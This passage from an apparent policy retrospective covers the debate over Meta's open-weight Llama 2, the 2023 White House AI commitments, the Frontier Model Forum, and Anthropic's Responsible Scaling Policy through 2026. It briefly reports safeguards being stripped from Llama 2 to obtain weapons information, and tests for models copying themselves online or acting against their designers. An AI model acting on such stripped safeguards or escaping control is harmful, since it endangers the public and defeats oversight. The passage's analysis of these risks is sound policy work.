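The Initiative is right about the term, but its definition would have required Meta to permit the uses that most worried critics of open weights. A model that anyone can download carries much the same risks whatever its licence is called.

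### The argument over openness

Meta (2023) said at the launch that its approach "promotes transparency and access". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the fuller case on 13 September, at a closed forum on AI in the US Senate. Zuckerberg (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, told the senators that Meta was not made up of "zealots" and did not open everything, but that an open approach often created more value. His reasons were as follows:

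- If American companies release the leading open models, they can set the world's technical standards and work with the US government on important issues. Zuckerberg said that the next best open model came from Abu Dhabi.
- Developers can build in safeguards by choosing the training data, red-teaming and fine-tuning, and cloud companies can add filters for the many people who use the models through them.
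- Open source software is generally safer, because more people can look for faults and share the solutions.
- Free access lets smaller businesses and individuals compete.

Critics replied that a company cannot recall weights once it has released them, and that other people can train the safeguards away. This is a serious problem for Zuckerberg's third reason. Programmers can usually find the lines that cause a fault in ordinary open source software and publish a fix, which most users want to install. Nobody can read a language model's weights this way. Outsiders can discover harmful behaviour, and their research may improve the next model, but a person who wants the harmful behaviour will keep the old one.

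According to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Press Herald, Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, told the same forum that his team had easily removed Llama 2's safeguards and that the model had then provided dangerous information about weapons. Zuckerberg replied that anyone can find that information on the internet. The report relied on two people familiar with the meeting, and Meta declined to comment.

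Zuckerberg's reply was reasonable for a model that was well behind GPT-4. The important question is how much a model adds to what a person could already find with a search engine, and Harris's demonstration doesn't settle it. But if Llama 2 was safe because it could provide no dangerous information that wasn't already public, then its safeguards weren't what made it safe, and the same defence will fail for any future model that can provide more. Meta's red-teaming does little to address this concern, since the testers it describes tried to trick the model with prompts, whereas Harris's team had altered it.

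Harris also objected to how Meta had made the decision, saying in a statement that the company had "unilaterally decided for the whole world" what was safe. Clark had made nearly the same point in No. 335, writing that anyone with enough money and skill could change the digital commons and that "no one will (or can?) stop you". Meta signed the White House commitments three days after it released Llama 2, but it was not a founder of the Frontier Model Forum. After the Senate meeting, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that some open models were fine but future ones might not be, and that companies would have to evaluate them as they went.

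Zuckerberg partly agreed with that. He promised that Meta would reconsider its approach if AI systems came close to superintelligence.

### Meta's policy since then

Meta no longer releases its strongest models. In 2023 Fortune described Llama 2 as the company's "latest and greatest" AI technology. By the summer of 2026, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*, the Llama family had underwhelmed Silicon Valley and seemed likely to be retired. Meta had hired a new research team and begun to focus on proprietary models it could charge for.

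It then partly reversed course. In August 2026 Meta released the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer and promised to release those of a version of a larger model, Muse Spark 1.2, Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported. The larger model came out on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. It has 816 billion parameters, nearly 12 times as many as the largest Llama 2, and a context window of a million tokens, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It uses only 42 billion of those parameters at a time, and Meta says it can run on high-end Apple desktop computers. The release included software for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), so other developers can retrain the model with the kinds of methods Meta used on Llama 2-Chat. But Meta is keeping a more advanced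 model, Muse Wonder, to itself, Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

Money explains this at least as well as Zuckerberg's promise to reconsider does. If anything, his public argument for openness has become stronger. He told Axios that he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks that others discuss, which puts him on one side of a question that Clark had left open in No. 337. He also wrote that a policy delaying American releases by even a month could add significant risk to the country's lead. He partly answered the sort of complaint Harris had made by saying that Meta's independent board would be able to approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each release met them.

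His hope that American companies would set the standard for open models has not come true so far. The best open-weight models now come from China. Meta claims only that Muse Spark Open is the most capable one from the United States, and Reflection's Beam also trails the Chinese models.

The evidence that Clark hoped the release would generate is still patchy. Meta's own Code Llama, which he covered a month after Llama 2, is evidence of benefit because it showed how quickly a developer could turn the base model into a much better programming tool. The Toronto researchers' prototype worm is among the clearest signs of danger, but it was an experiment and ran on a newer open-weight model, not Llama 2. Neither example is much evidence of what ordinary users or criminals did with Llama 2. OpenAI and Anthropic can look for misuse in the requests that reach their computers, but Meta receives no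 record of requests when people run a downloaded model on their own machines.

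## The companies' promises: the White House commitments, the Frontier Model Forum and Anthropic's scaling policy

Three days after releasing Llama 2, Meta joined six other companies in making safety promises to the White House. In *Import AI*, Clark wrote much less about these promises than about the model. No. 335, the first issue after the White House announcement and the founding of the Frontier Model Forum, mentions neither. Nor do Nos. 337, 339 and 341, so Clark had no occasion in these issues to disclose Anthropic's part in either.

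The newsletter mostly covers research, which may partly explain this. But in No. 339 Clark covered the British government's plans for an AI safety summit, and wrote that AI governance had a history of "lots of grand pronouncements and relatively little action" until recently. He didn't say whether he counted the White House commitments, then six weeks old, as pronouncements or action. Clark could reasonably decline to review his own employer's promises, but he could have told readers he was doing so.

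### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight pledges on 21 July 2023:

1. Red-team models, using both staff and outsiders, for risks such as biological weapons and hacking.
2. Share information about dangers with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from theft.
4. Encourage outsiders to report faults, for example by paying rewards.
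5. Develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI made a picture or recording.
6. Publish what models can do, where they fail and how people should use them.
7. Study AI's risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with major problems such as climate change and cancer.

Several of these pledges, including the one on red-teaming, applied only to future models. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text explicitly targeted frontier models, which it defined as "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of the current frontier. Every model already on the market, including Llama 2, was therefore exempt. Meta could also have released a much more powerful successor without outside testing and kept its word, as long as the new model was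 no more powerful than GPT-4.

Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House then changed the definition to cover any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. This was an improvement, because the pledges now covered new models from companies well behind OpenAI. Apple signed in July 2024.

The commitments were non-binding, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* reported that week, and the White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept them. Some, such as the promise to work on "advancing privacy", were so vague that a company could hardly break them. Others described what companies already did. Meta, for example, had red-teamed Llama 2 before it signed.

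Supporters saw the pledges as a base for later rules. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS called them "a valuable first step" that must lead to binding regulation (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The blogger thezvi called them "a foundation for the future". The companies said they intended to keep the pledges until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Biden followed up with an executive order on AI in October 2023, but Donald Trump cancelled it in January 2025, and the pledges remained without anyone to enforce them.

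### Did the companies keep their word?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the most thorough answer in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scores all 16 signatories. They split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insiders who might steal its weights. Two of them separately answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

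The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%.

Companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right. Each company could earn three points, and the five that earned any got at most two each, so the average is at most 10 points out of 48, or 20.8%.) Eight companies scored zero on encouraging outsiders to report faults. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

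These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it scores zero, even though some secrecy about security is sensible. Other scores are too high. The highest average, 92.2%, was for watermarking and similar methods, partly because companies that made no pictures or recordings automatically got full marks. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell how much of this the companies would have done anyway. For example, all 16 reported what their models could do, which any company with a product to sell has good reason to do.

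The study shows that, well over a year later, the public had no way of knowing whether companies had kept many of their promises, though it can't show that companies broke them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what would count as fulfilment and require companies to publish evidence, perhaps six months after signing. A government should probably ask for at least this much in return for the good publicity companies get.

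### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July, five days after the White House announcement. The pledge on sharing information included a commitment to set up or join a body for this purpose, which the Forum helped its founders do.

The Forum aimed to advance safety research, identify good practice, share knowledge with governments and researchers, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change. To join, a company had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to making them safe, and contribute to the Forum's joint work. The founders defined frontier models as those that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones, which, taken literally, would have excluded a company whose models only equalled the best. The tests of commitment were loose enough to give the founders considerable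 choice over whom to admit. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

In October 2023 the Forum and several philanthropists announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. This was a small sum for an industry in which Inflection alone had just raised $1.3 billion, as Clark had reported in No. 334. The Forum has also published technical reports on how companies can put their safety policies into practice. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new abilities in their models. This agreement is probably the most useful thing the Forum has produced, since a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. But outsiders can't easily judge how much the members tell each other.

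The Forum's six members took the top six places in Wang and colleagues' ranking, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership probably explains little of this gap. The members include some of the richest companies in the world, and most of the pledges were written with developers like them in mind. The researchers also awarded one of the 30 points largely for belonging to the Forum, but that adds only 3.3 percentage points to a company's score.

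### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September. No. 341 came out six days later, and Clark did not mention the policy there either.

Anthropic (2023) limited its scaling policy to catastrophic risks, meaning disasters that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2023) said that people could cause such a disaster by deliberately misusing a model, for instance to make biological weapons, or that a model could cause one by acting on its own against its designers' intentions.

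The idea came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. Amodei explained the need for it at the British summit that autumn, as Hatfield-Dodds records in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*. He asked the audience to imagine that any new model of car might suddenly be able to do something dangerous, such as accelerate to supersonic speeds. He argued that AI developers are in that position, so they need to test often for new dangers and decide in advance how to respond.

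The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs:

| Level | What the model can do | Example or status in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Poses no meaningful catastrophic risk | A chess program |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but its help is unreliable or no better than a search engine's | Claude 2 |
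| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or can act on its own to a limited degree | No known model |
| ASL-4 | Much greater potential for misuse and independent action | Anthropic had not yet defined it |

Each level came with security and release measures. At ASL-3, Anthropic had to protect the weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them. It also could not release the model if expert red-teamers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. By contrast, the White House pledge on red-teaming only required companies to run the tests, whatever the results. Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

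Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods, to find out when it was approaching the next level. It would also test every three months, because better tools and fine-tuning can make an existing model more dangerous. Some tests measured whether the model gave people much more help with weapons than they could get elsewhere. Others checked whether it could do the kind of work it would need to survive and copy itself on the internet.

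Anthropic designed these tests to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If a model becomes dangerous at 600 units, the warning should come at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units, finds nothing, and doesn't test again until 396. The warning then comes late, but the model is still a third below the dangerous level.

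Now suppose that Anthropic gets this warning and hasn't finished its ASL-3 security. It would have to act as follows:

1. It stops training the model, because more training could produce dangerous weights that it can't protect from thieves.
2. It completes the security measures, however long they take, and only then resumes training.
3. When the model is ready, red-teamers try to get catastrophic help from it. If they succeed, Anthropic improves the safeguards and holds back the release until they fail.

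Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, called this commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Pausing could be very expensive, since competitors could carry on. The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic said it might then loosen the restrictions after consulting governments.

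### Who judges the company?

AI safety researchers quickly disagreed about the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023) lists posts titled "RSPs are pauses done right" and "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong".

The critics mainly objected that Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran the tests, interpreted the results and could change the rules. In industries such as nuclear power, a regulator decides how much risk is acceptable, and the company then has to show that it stays below that level. Anthropic never specified in its policy what probability of catastrophe it would accept. Words such as "substantially" and "meaningful" also left a lot to the judgement of people whose company would lose money by pausing.

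Evan Hubinger, who wrote the post in favour and worked at Anthropic, argued that companies could actually agree to a conditional pause. If a company had to stop immediately, it would be giving up its business without knowing when it could start again. A scaling policy places little burden on a company until a model becomes dangerous, and it specifies what the company must do to resume. Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, thought such policies would help but couldn't replace regulation.

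Both sides could point to Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold, so it applied the ASL-3 measures as a precaution. They were ready, so it didn't need to pause. This was roughly how the policy was meant to work, and the prospect of a delay had probably made Anthropic prepare sooner. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Whatever the merits of that change, a standard doesn't constrain a company much if the company can change it just before having to meet it.

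The policy also influenced the law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits such frameworks with providing a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. This is better evidence that the supporters' hopes in 2023 were justified than anything that followed from the White House pledges, although these laws leave companies much freedom over what to promise.

### What happened to the promise to pause

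Anthropic has revised the policy often. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts nine versions. The promise to pause depended on the AI Safety Levels, which are no longer central to the policy.

In version 3.0 of the policy, announced in February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do (Anthropic, 2026). It argued mainly that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. This may well be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The argument also weakens Hubinger's defence, because it suggests that the company could accept a conditional pause only while the condition was still remote.

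Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It relies mainly on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for safety work, and Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are. The old levels remain in an appendix of notes, and another appendix covers commitments relating to competitors.

Anthropic has met some of its new goals. It had planned to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks by January 2027 that was at least as good as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it achieved this in October 2026 with an automated system, which it compared with the results of reward programmes for its biological weapons safeguards. The work is useful and was finished nearly three months early, but missing a goal of this kind would not have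 obliged Anthropic to stop anything.

Anthropic has been more open about these revisions than most of its competitors. Zhu studied the safety policies of 12 developers and followed 710 commitments through 12 revisions. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and the developers' own accounts failed to clearly identify 64% of the important ones. Since version 2.2, Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every change to its policy. (Zhu used a Claude model for the first round of coding, and no other person independently checked the results, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

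The new policy also gives outsiders a larger role. Anthropic changed it in April 2026 so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can request external reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers.

Anthropic can still choose to delay a model when no test result or rule requires it, and it did so in late 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it, and announced a delay to Anthropic's latest frontier model. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), the delay will last at least six weeks, and Amodei said he could extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.
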